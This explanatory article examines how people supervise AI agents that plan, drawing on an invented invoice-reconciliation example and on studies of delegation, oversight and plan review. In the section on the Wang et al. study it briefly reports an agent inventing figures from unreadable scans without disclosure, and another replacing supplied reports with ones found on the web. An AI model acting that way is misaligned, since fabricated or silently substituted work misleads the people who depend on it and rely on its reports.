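# AI agents that plan and people who supervise: dividing decisions, and what fails when the agent's steps are hidden

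## What it means for AI to plan and people to supervise

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that chooses its own steps towards a goal and acts through tools such as a browser, a code runner or a payment system. In many workplaces, people now give agents work they used to do themselves. They set the goal, review what the agent proposes, watch it or leave it running, and accept or reject the result. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues attribute what is new about today's agents to two advances. Generative models can take instructions in ordinary language and do many kinds of task, and tools let these models change files, spend money or run programs. Software developers have gone furthest with this way of working, and most of the research is about them.

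### One task from goal to result

In an invented example, Marta runs accounts payable at a manufacturer that receives 400 supplier invoices in September. She gives an agent the goal of reconciling the invoices (matching each one to an order and a delivery record) and preparing the payments. Marta is the supervisor, which means she answers for the agent's work and can direct, stop or reject it.

The agent first drafts a plan, which is a list of steps it proposes before acting or revises as it works. It will collect the invoices, read the supplier and amount from each, match them, treat any difference under 2 per cent as a match, remove duplicates and build a payment file. The 2 per cent rule is a planning decision, a choice about what to do, which approach to take or what counts as done. An execution decision is a choice about how to carry out a step, such as which database query to run or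 which blurred scan to read again. Researchers have begun to measure how people and agents share the two kinds of decision. Marta and the agent are co-planning if they edit the draft together before anything runs, for example by tightening the tolerance for one steel supplier.

An intermediate step is anything the agent does, assumes or discards between receiving the goal and delivering the result. Suppose a supplier sends two invoices for the same amount on consecutive days, for two separate deliveries, and the agent drops the second because it assumes it is a duplicate. What Marta sees of this depends on the trace, the record of intermediate steps that the system shows her. It can include actions, stated reasons, summaries and screenshots. A step is opaque when she cannot see it, cannot follow it in the time she has, or sees it only through an inaccurate account. Dropping the invoice would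 be opaque if the trace omitted it, mentioned it only two thousand lines down, or reported a "confirmed duplicate" when the agent had confirmed nothing.

At some points the agent stops for Marta. An approval prompt is a request for her to allow one specific action before it runs, such as sending the payment file to the bank. Escalation passes a whole decision from the agent, or from an automated check, to a person. For example, when a supplier's bank details have changed, somebody has to find out why. The agent then produces a file of 388 payments and a list of 11 exceptions. Marta makes the acceptance decision when she judges that this output is good enough to use. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and this one is wrong because 388 and 11 add up to 399.

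### Sheridan's supervisory control

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described this kind of arrangement decades before language models existed. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army report on air defence, trace his idea to spaceflight. Signals to a distant craft take minutes or hours, so people on the ground cannot steer it by hand. Sheridan proposed splitting control between people on the ground and a computer on board. He called the general form supervisory control, in which a person deals with a computer and the computer deals with the process being controlled. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, liken that computer to a knowledgeable member of staff.

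The person keeps five functions. Planning means setting the goals, constraints and strategy. Teaching means turning the strategy into commands the machine can execute. Monitoring means checking whether the machine is doing what the supervisor intended, and intervening means revising the commands or taking over by hand. Learning means using the experience next time. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, also listed discovering when the machine has failed or finished as a separate, sixth function.

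With an old-fashioned payment program, Marta would decide to pay only for delivered goods, enter the matching rules on a settings screen, watch the count of exceptions, and stop the run to correct a rule. In this inner loop, she goes from intervening back to teaching, perhaps several times in an afternoon. In the outer loop, she uses what she learned from the finished job to plan for October. Hawley and colleagues count three loops because they include monitoring, where one odd reading leads to another look.

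### The same framework applied to coding agents

*The Work Behind Delegation* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, September 2026) builds on Sheridan's framework to describe how developers supervise coding agents. The researchers studied 19 developers who had at least three years' experience and used agents regularly. In a 90-minute remote session, each developer gave a short interview, worked for about 40 minutes on a task from their own project while thinking aloud, and then drew a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers drafted their own framework from eight of the sessions and checked it against the other eleven, which led them to remove one stage and add one loop.

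The final version has seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets. (This is more detailed than the four forms of oversight that Dhanorkar and colleagues found among developers.) Sheridan's first round of teaching is now part of planning, because a plan in plain language also serves as the instruction. Developers revise the plan, often with the agent's help, until it describes what they want. Wait is a new stage, in which people turn to other agents, other work or, in one case, YouTube while the agent runs for a long stretch. Review, which Sheridan counted as part of monitoring, is now a separate stage where the developer inspects finished work and finds the gaps that the agent filled by guessing. The developer then either prompts the agent again, which is what remains of Teach, or makes the correction by hand. Some of what the supervisor learns now goes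 into files that the agent reads on the next job. For Marta, that would be a note listing the suppliers that send two identical invoices in a week.

Park and colleagues then read 102 discussion threads, with 12,912 comments, from three developer forums on Reddit, dated between May and August 2026. In the 30 threads they coded first, they marked 366 passages about Review and only 73 about Monitor. This is consistent with people leaving the agent alone and checking its work at the end, but the counts reflect what developers write about, not how they spend their time. The sample also deliberately favours talk of supervision, because the researchers used a language model to tag the threads and chose those with the most tagged passages.

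Developers faced three demands across several stages of the work. They had to keep the agent's work in line with what they meant, since agents added to the scope or altered the criteria as they went. They also had to hold the code to a higher standard than just working, and keep understanding a codebase they were no longer writing. To cope, they put effort in early by setting explicit non-goals, a list of files the agent may touch and a one-line definition of done. Some had other agents watch and review the work, often using agents from a different company to avoid shared blind spots. They also turned repeated corrections into standing rules or automatic checks. One developer pointed out that an agent can read a written rule and quietly give it less weight as the job goes on, whereas a check written in code runs every time.

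The study did not compare outcomes, so it does not show how well any of this works. Some forum users claim that a tight enough plan lets the agent finish in a single pass, but these are their own reports. The observed tasks were short. The researchers also showed participants Sheridan's stages before asking for the diagrams, and concede that this may have influenced what people drew. They suggest that the framework could extend to office work, but warn that goals there are often vaguer and that no test suite can establish whether the output is right. Invoices are a middle case, because it is clear whether a sum agrees, but whether a 1.8 per cent difference is acceptable depends on the supplier.

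### Five roles for the person

How much of this work falls to the supervisor depends on how the agent is set up. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent that must ask before every action has little autonomy. Sheridan had earlier proposed a ten-step scale, from a computer that offers no help to one that ignores the operator. Feng and colleagues use five levels, each named after the user's role.

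| User's role | Who plans | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user | Runs the whole workflow; the agent helps on request or makes suggestions |
| Collaborator | User and agent | Edits the plan, divides the tasks, can take over the agent's work at any time |
| Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Comments, pauses the agent, asks for changes; may have no means of taking over |
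| Approver | The agent; the user sees the plan | Signs off consequential actions, supplies passwords, resolves blockages |
| Observer | The agent | Reads the activity log; has only an emergency off-switch |

In the first case, Marta is a collaborator. The agent drafts its plan and waits for her to review it. She changes the tolerance and chooses to handle the two suppliers she is in dispute with while the agent matches the rest. When she sees it discarding an invoice she recognises, she takes over that step.

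As an approver, Marta has the same agent with the same tools. Before the run, she specifies that changed bank details and the final payment file need her consent. The agent displays its plan but does not wait for comments, so the 2 per cent rule takes effect unless she reads it and objects. The agent asks her to decide only on a handful of prompts and then the file. Feng and colleagues think this level suits work with many low-stakes choices, but they leave open how to keep an approver from rubber-stamping and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential. Both questions apply to Marta's work. Most of her 400 matches are low-stakes, but the agent would not have asked about the duplicate, because it took the matter for routine. The levels are a conceptual scheme and are not based on measurements. Still, they show a drawback of being an approver, since the agent does not ask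 for her view at the planning stage, where many of the developers in Park and colleagues' threads put their effort.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why such supervision is hard. It covers process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that designers may regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but they still leave him the tasks they cannot work out how to automate. These form an arbitrary collection, and his main job becomes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

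Taking over requires more skill than normal running, because something has usually gone wrong already. But manual skills fade without use, and an expert who has spent a long time only watching may be a novice again. Operators learn how the process behaves only by acting and seeing what happens, and that knowledge also fades without frequent use. They also lack a picture of the plant's current state. Bainbridge mentions that manual operators might arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone called to an emergency doesn't have that time.

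Citing vigilance experiments, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody must notice when the alarm is faulty. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator faces a difficulty, because the firm installed the computer to make these decisions better than the operator does, and now wants the operator to judge them. She called this an impossible task. If a person must check the details, she argued, the computer has to decide by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even where this is technically less efficient. Otherwise an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace it back to the point of disagreement.

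Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and gave no failure rates, but it applies uncomfortably well to AI agents. After a year with the agent, Marta sees only the invoices it could not settle, and she no longer does the easy matching that taught her how each supplier behaves. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

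### When the agent also writes the plan

In the plants Bainbridge described, the process had target values, and a display could show the operator the target beside the reading. People still set the strategy. As late as 2005, Hawley and colleagues could treat planning and problem-solving as the operator's work almost by definition. An agent that writes its own plan takes over part of that work, and the supervisor loses an independent standard to monitor against. Suppose the agent reads "September's invoices" as those dated in September, when Marta meant those due for payment in September. Its actions all match its plan, so checking them against the plan won't reveal the mistake. Marta has to compare the plan itself with what she meant, which may not be written down anywhere.

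Marta also can't rely on knowing the rules the machine follows. Bansal and colleagues note that nobody can perfectly anticipate what a present-day agent will do, even when it often succeeds. The plan may also be hard to review. In *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog post that applies Bainbridge to agents, Friedrichsen describes plans of fifty to several hundred lines that sound completely certain and are usually right, but occasionally contain an error deep in the text. He also describes a burden that plant operators did not have in this form: the supervisor must direct the agent, which resembles managing people, and he has not yet seen anyone receive training for it. His post is one practitioner's commentary and presents no data. He grants that office work seldom demands a reaction within seconds, so Marta is better off than the plant operator in this respect. Bainbridge's simplest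 remedy was to shut the process down where that is easy and cheap, and pausing an invoice run costs very little until the money has left the bank.

### Workflow collapse

Supervision of this kind can stop being worthwhile in two ways. "Workflow collapse" is used here as a working label for both, though it is not a standard term in the research.

In its first form, checking and repair take more time than the agent saves. Suppose Marta needs five minutes per invoice by hand, or about 33 hours for the month. With the agent, she spends two hours on the plan, nearly 27 hours checking matches at four minutes each, and five hours on repairs. The total is about 34 hours, so the agent has made her slower. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aid because the operator made the decisions anyway and also had to check the computer.

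In the second form, Marta approves the payments without really checking them. She opens the payment file, scrolls, and approves 388 lines in ten minutes, about a second and a half for each. Every payment has a recorded human approval and the hours saved look excellent, but if an invoice goes missing, the supplier will probably be the first to notice. The first form can easily lead to the second, because if Marta's director tells her to bring the 34 hours down, checking is by far the largest item she can cut.

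## Deciding which judgements to hand over

Marta could reduce her 34 hours without rubber-stamping if she stopped giving every decision the same attention. The order in which the agent reads the invoices barely matters, while the tolerance for a match affects the whole payment file. Feng and colleagues' five roles describe a whole job, but a supervisor can also choose a role for each decision within it. To do that, Marta first needs a list of the decisions.

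### Splitting the job and testing each decision

The planning decisions in the invoice job include which invoices belong to September, what counts as a match and what must be true before the job is finished. The execution decisions concern queries, scans and file formats. The acceptance decision is whether the payment file is good enough to send. Some decisions are hard to place, such as dropping a suspected duplicate. This looks like execution because the agent does it halfway through the matching, but it depends on a rule nobody chose, which treats two invoices as duplicates if they come from the same supplier, for the same amount, on consecutive days. Marta should look for rules like this when she writes her list, since the agent will apply them whether or not anyone has agreed to them.

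Three tests then help her assign each decision. They are rules of thumb, not experimental findings.

*Can she check the result quickly?* Checking has to take much less time than doing the work. Adding up payments and exceptions to see whether they come to 400 takes seconds. Checking a match takes her four minutes and doing it by hand takes five, so handing over the matching saves her only a minute per match until she finds a faster check. She could have an ordinary program compare the amounts and then look only at the matches where they differ.

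*Can she undo it?* A wrong database query takes a few seconds to run again. Marta can correct a wrong match until the payment file goes to the bank, but after that she has to ask a supplier for the money back. So a person's decision is most useful just before the file is sent. She also has to notice a mistake before she can undo it. She could restore the dropped invoice in a minute, but she doesn't know it is missing.

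*Does the judgement depend on values, or on knowledge the agent lacks?* Marta can sometimes supply missing knowledge. Once she has written down that the steel supplier delivers twice a week, the agent can handle that supplier's invoices properly. But the decision to pay a struggling supplier early, or to hold back money during a dispute, depends on how the firm wants to treat people. A better agent might predict Marta's choice more accurately, but she would still be responsible for it.

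| Decision | Cheap to check? | Can she undo it? | Values or missing knowledge? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which invoices count as September's (planning) | Yes, once she has said what she means | Yes, before payment | Yes, her intention | Marta |
| The 2 per cent tolerance (planning) | No, there is no right answer to compare it with | Yes, before payment | Yes, it depends on the supplier | Marta, from options the agent prepares |
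| Which database query to run (execution) | Yes, by counting records | Yes | No | Agent |
| How to read a blurred scan (execution) | Yes, if the order shows the amount | Yes, before payment | Rarely | Agent; unreadable scans go to Marta |
| Whether to drop a suspected duplicate (execution, with an unstated rule) | Yes, against the delivery records | Only if somebody notices | Yes, the supplier's habits | Agent flags it, Marta decides |
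| Whether to release the payment file (acceptance) | Partly: totals are quick, 388 lines are not | Hardly, once the bank has paid | Yes | Marta |

The tests can disagree. The tolerance is easy to change before payment, which favours leaving it to the agent, but it depends on how much error the firm will accept from each supplier. When a decision depends on values in this way, it makes sense for a person to make it, even if it is easy to reverse. The agent can still do much of the analysis, for instance by showing that a 1 per cent tolerance would send Marta 40 exceptions instead of 11.

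### How people and coding agents share decisions

Software developers already divide their work in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people held with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning and execution, and credited each one to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

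The study has no separate category for acceptance, so the figures leave open who judged the finished work, or whether anyone did.

The researchers also counted actions, such as reading a file or running a command. A typical session had about four user prompts, and Claude took around ten actions on average in response to each. It took about eight actions per prompt where users made more than 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 where Claude made more than 80 per cent of the planning decisions. People who hand over planning therefore tend to hear from the agent less often.

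Success varied with how well the user knew the subject. The model rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user corrected Claude or the other way round. The rating applied to the task, not to the person's job. In one of Anthropic's illustrations, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert because they specify exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and catch the case it gets wrong.

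Novices reached what Anthropic calls verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users rated intermediate or higher. To count as verified, a session needed a model's judgement that the user had achieved their aim and hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests. On a looser measure that includes partial success, novices reached 77 per cent and the others 91 to 92 per cent. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it with no code produced 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Experts set off about 12 actions with each prompt and novices about five, so knowing the subject didn't mean directing every step.

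A background in programming mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people in other occupations. This is encouraging for Marta, who knows suppliers but not code.

All of this depends on how a model classified the transcripts. Anthropic compared some labels with automatic logs and found, for example, that over 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code did contain code changes, but these logs don't show who made a decision. The company says the classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions, and acknowledges that some sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as a standard.

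The study has other limitations. Its list of decisions could easily omit an assumption that the agent never mentions, like the one about Marta's duplicate. The shares also count trivial and crucial planning decisions equally, so the 30 per cent that Claude made might include the most important one. The method may partly create the link between expertise and success, because a user who asks for tests looks more expert and also leaves more evidence of success. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject, from users in the same broad occupation group, but that doesn't remove this problem. The study also leaves out jobs that run without a user present, where Claude probably makes more of the decisions. Anthropic says these jobs are a substantial share of activity.

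### What AI laboratories report about their own work

For *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI classified the text that its researchers' coding agents had written, rather than decisions, using a scheme from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scheme divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agent output grew in every category between January and August 2026, notably in technical help and in monitoring experiments, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total.

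The measurement counted tokens, which are words or fragments of words. This understates the amount of planning, because a decision to abandon an experiment may take one sentence, while the experiment's code may take thousands of lines. The count also covers only what agents wrote, so it misses a plan that two researchers agree on over lunch. The finding fits the company's own account of its work, in which people set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

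People also had to step in during execution. OpenAI used a classifier to judge whether agents succeeded on tasks with a known outcome, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. In the most recent six months, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one human intervention. We can't tell from the count whether people were correcting the goal or helping the agent past a technical fault. Either way, a supervisor who hands over a day's work should expect to be needed before the end. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes people deciding what needs doing while several agents each take on bounded pieces of the work.

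Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, grades the company's AI research and development on a scale that Epoch AI devised. The scale starts at AL0, where AI has no part in the work. At AL3, AI "collaborates", meaning it can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. An AL5 system would find the problem, decide how to solve it, then build, test and deploy the solution with nobody involved.

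Anthropic rated 26 per cent of its AI R&D work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The company based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages. It admits that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports.

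"Leads" is a confusing word for this because the person who leads a project normally chooses its aims, but at AL4 a human still writes the prompt and supervises. The label describes how much of the task the AI carries out, and a person may still have made the most important planning decision in a single sentence.

An outside review supports this reading. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's finding that the company's researchers use the models mainly as assistants, though METR also saw signs that autonomous contributions could soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026),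 said METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Outsiders can't fully check METR's work because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

All these measures could describe the same job. Suppose Marta makes seven of the ten planning decisions for her September invoices, or 70 per cent. The agent's planning fills one page of a 200-page log, which is negligible by volume. The job succeeds after Marta intervenes once, to correct the tolerance for the steel supplier. A rater could put the job at AL4 because the agent did most of the work from a general goal, or at AL3 if Marta directed it closely.

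The measures also cover different people and dates. The Claude Code study covers a broad set of users up to April, while the index covers one AI company in August, using newer models. Some of the difference may therefore be a real shift towards handing over more, but these figures can't show how much.

Directing agents takes work. In a study of its own staff, Anthropic found that setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Marta should weigh the time she spends writing rules and answering questions against the time she saves by delegating.

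### Dividing work by how programmable each step is

The tests above concern what the supervisor can check, undo or judge, but they don't establish which steps an agent does well. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) approaches that question by comparing recordings of people and agents doing the same 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The researchers hired 48 freelance professionals, three for each task, and ran four agent set-ups: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source agent OpenHands, once with GPT-4o and once with Claude Sonnet 4. A language model grouped the recorded actions into steps and matched the human steps with the agents' steps, and the researchers refined the matches by hand.

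People and agents shared 83 per cent of their steps, almost always in the same order. But the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including slides and logos, whereas people used applications such as Excel and PowerPoint. So a plan that looks familiar to Marta may turn into code that she can't read, which makes it harder for her to supervise.

On tasks that both humans and agents completed, the agents took 88.3 per cent less time. OpenHands cost $0.94 per task with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, while the freelancers charged $24.79 on average. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower than the humans', and some failures were hard to spot. In one task close to Marta's, an agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read them, so it invented plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning this. Another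 agent struggled to extract figures from company reports the user had supplied, and searched the web for reports instead.

Wang and colleagues propose dividing work by how programmable each step is. An agent can take readily programmable steps such as cleaning a spreadsheet, because a program does these reliably and handles ten thousand rows as easily as ten. Designing a logo is half programmable, because code can produce a logo but there is no clear procedure for getting from the request to a good one. The least programmable steps depend on seeing, as with the scanned bills, and they suggest leaving these to people for now.

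In one demonstration, a person and an agent divided up a data analysis task this way. Manus had failed the task because it couldn't find the right files. The person collected the files, the agent did the analysis correctly, and together they finished 68.7 per cent faster than the person working alone. In another demonstration, an agent received the steps that a human had followed with the scanned bills, then viewed the bills one at a time and entered them correctly. These demonstrations illustrate how the idea could work, but they didn't test it across many jobs.

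The recordings also offer tentative evidence that handing over whole tasks slows people down. About a quarter of the human workflows involved AI tools. People who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3 per cent faster than those who used none, while people who gave it the entire task worked 17.7 per cent slower, partly because they had to check and debug the result. However, three-quarters of the AI users were in the faster group, so the slowdown figure is based on roughly three recordings. The researchers add that the people who relied on AI for everything may have had less expertise.

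The models in this study are also old, and agents have improved much since. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, though a Claude model judged the results. An agent today may well read Marta's scans correctly. The case for dividing work by step should hold even as failure rates change, but which steps are easy or hard for agents will keep changing too, so she would need to test her own agent on a sample of her scans.

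Whether a judgement can be programmed also doesn't determine who should make it. Applying a 2 per cent tolerance takes one line of code, but no program can establish that 2 per cent is the right figure.

### Letting the agent plan more

If agents execute well, perhaps they should take over more of the planning too. Anthropic offers some evidence for this from its own researchers' Claude Code sessions between January and March 2026. It chose sessions in which a researcher was investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing, and found a moment in each where the researcher took a detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November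 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

The selection of cases limits what this shows. Anthropic chose the 129 moments because the researcher's decision had room for improvement, and says the test isn't a like-for-like comparison of human and model judgement. To check whether the judge was biased, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the person's next move was already strong. The judge preferred the models' suggestions in only about 20 per cent of those cases.

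Suppose that a share *p* of a researcher's decisions resemble the detours and the rest resemble the strong moves. The model's suggestion would then win 0.64*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) of the time, which exceeds one half only when *p* is above about 0.68. By this rough calculation, following the model every time would help only if more than two-thirds of the researcher's decisions resembled the detours. The threshold is only indicative, because many real decisions fit neither group and the 20 per cent is an approximate figure for several models. The comparison also rests on a judge's opinion of each suggestion, not on the result of carrying it out.

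The figures support asking the agent for a second opinion. Researchers on a detour usually don't know it, and a model that often proposes a better step at such moments is worth consulting, provided that they can still reject its advice when their own idea is strong. The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent in about five months also suggests that any fixed division of decisions will need revisiting.

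Agents have planned entire investigations after people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Anthropic describes one such case, which tested whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which designed every experiment themselves, closed 97 per cent using 800 cumulative hours of agent work and about $18,000 of computing. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so work can score very well and still not do what its owners want.

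This success came on a task where people had already supplied the goal and the score. The same was true to a lesser degree of the next-step comparison, where the researcher had already chosen the problem. Neither result is evidence that an agent should choose the goal. Anthropic reports that Claude's judgement still has large gaps when it has to choose goals, in engineering as well as research. The company also argues that models may acquire this judgement in time, as they have other skills they once lacked. If they do, lack of ability will be a weaker reason to leave the choice of goals to people.

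Marta's firm owes the money, and she answers for the payments however good the agent becomes. That is one reason not to let the agent define "done" or decide whether to accept the work. Another is that if the agent misreads "September's invoices" and then judges its own work by that reading, it will miss the mistake. A second agent might catch the mistake, but only if somebody has told it what Marta meant.

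Keeping these decisions with people slows the work. People take detours, and accepting work takes them so long that Anthropic now describes human code review as a bottleneck. A person can also have the formal right to decide but approve everything, so how often supervisors reject plans and actions matters as much as who has that right. Bainbridge's warning about fading skills also applies to planning if Marta hands all of it over.

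On this evidence, it is most sensible to split planning decisions between the agent and its supervisor. The agent can choose the method when the result is easy to check and undo, even if that choice is a planning decision in Anthropic's sense. Marta could let it choose the order of the suppliers, how to group the matches and which records to search first. She would still decide what counts as September, how much error to risk with each supplier, and whether to send the file to the bank.

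## Reviewing and changing the plan before work starts

Marta now knows which judgements are hers, but the agent works from its plan, so her decisions about September, tolerances and duplicates will affect its work only if the plan includes them. A correction takes her a minute of typing at this stage, but halfway through the run it may mean repeating two hundred matches.

### Five steps for reviewing a plan

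The procedure below is a rule of thumb, like the three tests for delegation, and some of its steps have better support than others.

1. Restate the goal. Before opening the agent's draft, Marta writes down what she wants: pay every invoice that falls due in September for goods the firm has received, and nothing in dispute. She then has an independent statement to compare the draft with.
2. List the assumptions. The agent sets out what it is taking for granted, including its rules for odd cases, and Marta corrects the list.
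3. Mark the irreversible steps. In this job, the main one is sending the file to the bank. Anything the agent emails to a supplier also belongs here.
4. State what would show that each step is done. Marta needs a count, a total or a list that she can look at. A line reading "invoices matched" only repeats the agent's claim.
5. Name the points where the agent must return. "Ask if anything looks unusual" leaves the agent to decide what is unusual, so Marta should give it a number or a specific event.

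A vague plan might read: collect September's invoices, match them to orders and deliveries, remove duplicates, resolve discrepancies, prepare the payments. Every step is sensible and Marta could approve it in ten seconds. But she couldn't tell from it which invoices the agent will collect, or what it will do with two that look the same. A checkable plan for the same work could look like this:

| Step | Assumption | Evidence that it is done | When the agent returns to Marta |
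|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the invoices | "September" means due for payment in September | The count agrees with the ledger | An invoice has no due date |
| Match them to orders and deliveries | A difference under 2 per cent is a match; 1 per cent for the steel supplier | Each match shows an order number, a delivery number and the difference | More than 20 invoices fail to match |
| Flag suspected duplicates, removing none | Two identical invoices may be for two deliveries | A list of pairs with their delivery records | For every pair |
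| Build the payment file | The bank details on record are current | Payments, exceptions and confirmed duplicates add up to the number collected | A supplier's bank details have changed |
| Send the file (irreversible) | Marta has accepted the file | The bank's confirmation | Always, before sending |

The sum in the fourth row would have exposed the missing invoice. The table is also far shorter than the several-hundred-line plans Friedrichsen describes, so Marta can realistically read all of it.

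Research only partly supports the second step. Hidden choices are a recognised problem with coding agents, and the benchmark in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) includes test sets for omitted requirements and for substitutions that change the meaning of the work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people found errors faster when the interface showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but they became more confident without becoming meaningfully more accurate. So Marta still has to check the assumptions against what she knows about her suppliers.

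### Why people trusted bad plans and damaged good ones

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when people take part in planning, in execution, in both or in neither. It analysed results from 248 people, out of 347 recruited online, who each worked through the same six everyday tasks. An agent drafted a plan of numbered steps and sub-steps, then turned each top-level step into one action in a simulated environment, so no real money moved.

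The researchers split the participants into four groups of about 60, which differed in whether participants could edit the plan before the run and whether they checked each action during it. Those who could edit the plan could add, delete, reword or split steps. Those who checked actions could approve each one, comment on it or replace it with their own. The researchers scored each plan from 1 to 5 and recorded whether the run gave a correct result. They also asked participants whether they trusted the plan, and counted that trust as calibrated if a person trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one.

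| Task | Score of the agent's draft | Correct with no involvement | Checked actions only | Edited plan only | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | 3 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Change alarms | 5 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
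| Average | 3.8 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

On average, people who both edited the plan and checked the actions got the best results, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The effects on single tasks are more informative. Editing the plan improved results on the currency exchange but worsened them on the alarms, and checking the actions improved results on the trip. Neither made people's trust better calibrated overall.

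The currency task shows how a plausible plan can mislead. The participant wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then, as a separate transaction, sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both under one top-level step, but the agent performed only one action per step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The plan looked complete and even had a sub-step for confirming the sale. In the two groups that couldn't edit it, 80 and 89 per cent of people trusted it to produce the right outcome, and it never did. He and colleagues think the plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of the request. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary how polished the plans looked.

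To see the fault, participants had to remember the tutorial's explanation of how the agent converts text into actions, because checking that the plan made sense wasn't enough. Most of those who could edit the plan missed the fault too, so the success rate rose only to 10 or 13 per cent.

The trust measure is too strict for the credit card task. The plan lacked a step for finding the full card number, so the measure counted anyone who trusted the plan as miscalibrated. But the agent got the right result 78 per cent of the time when nobody intervened, so trusting the plan was reasonable. The currency task is therefore better evidence of misplaced trust than the averages are.

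Editing also made some plans worse. Of the 121 people who could edit, 104 changed at least one plan. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Average quality fell for the TV repair and for all three tasks that started with a perfect plan. Some of this drop was unavoidable, since a perfect plan can't be improved. But participants also couldn't see which action each step would become, so they could easily delete a step that seemed redundant but contained a detail the agent needed. The study doesn't establish which edits lowered quality. The true drop may be somewhat larger, because the researchers excluded four people who had each produced more than three low-quality plans.

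Marta could make the same mistake by deleting "record the delivery number for each invoice" because it looks unnecessary, which would leave the duplicate check with no delivery numbers to compare. To guard against this, He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step while the person is still editing. Marta can request the same information by asking the agent, after each change, what it will now do differently.

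The agent in this experiment ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from early 2023 that is far behind today's, so its failure rates are a poor guide to those of a current agent. The experiment also can't show whether people review a plan differently when more is at stake, because all three high-risk tasks came with flawed plans and all three low-risk tasks with perfect ones. Still, people's tendency to believe a tidy plan doesn't depend on which model wrote it.

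### Planning together in Magentic-UI

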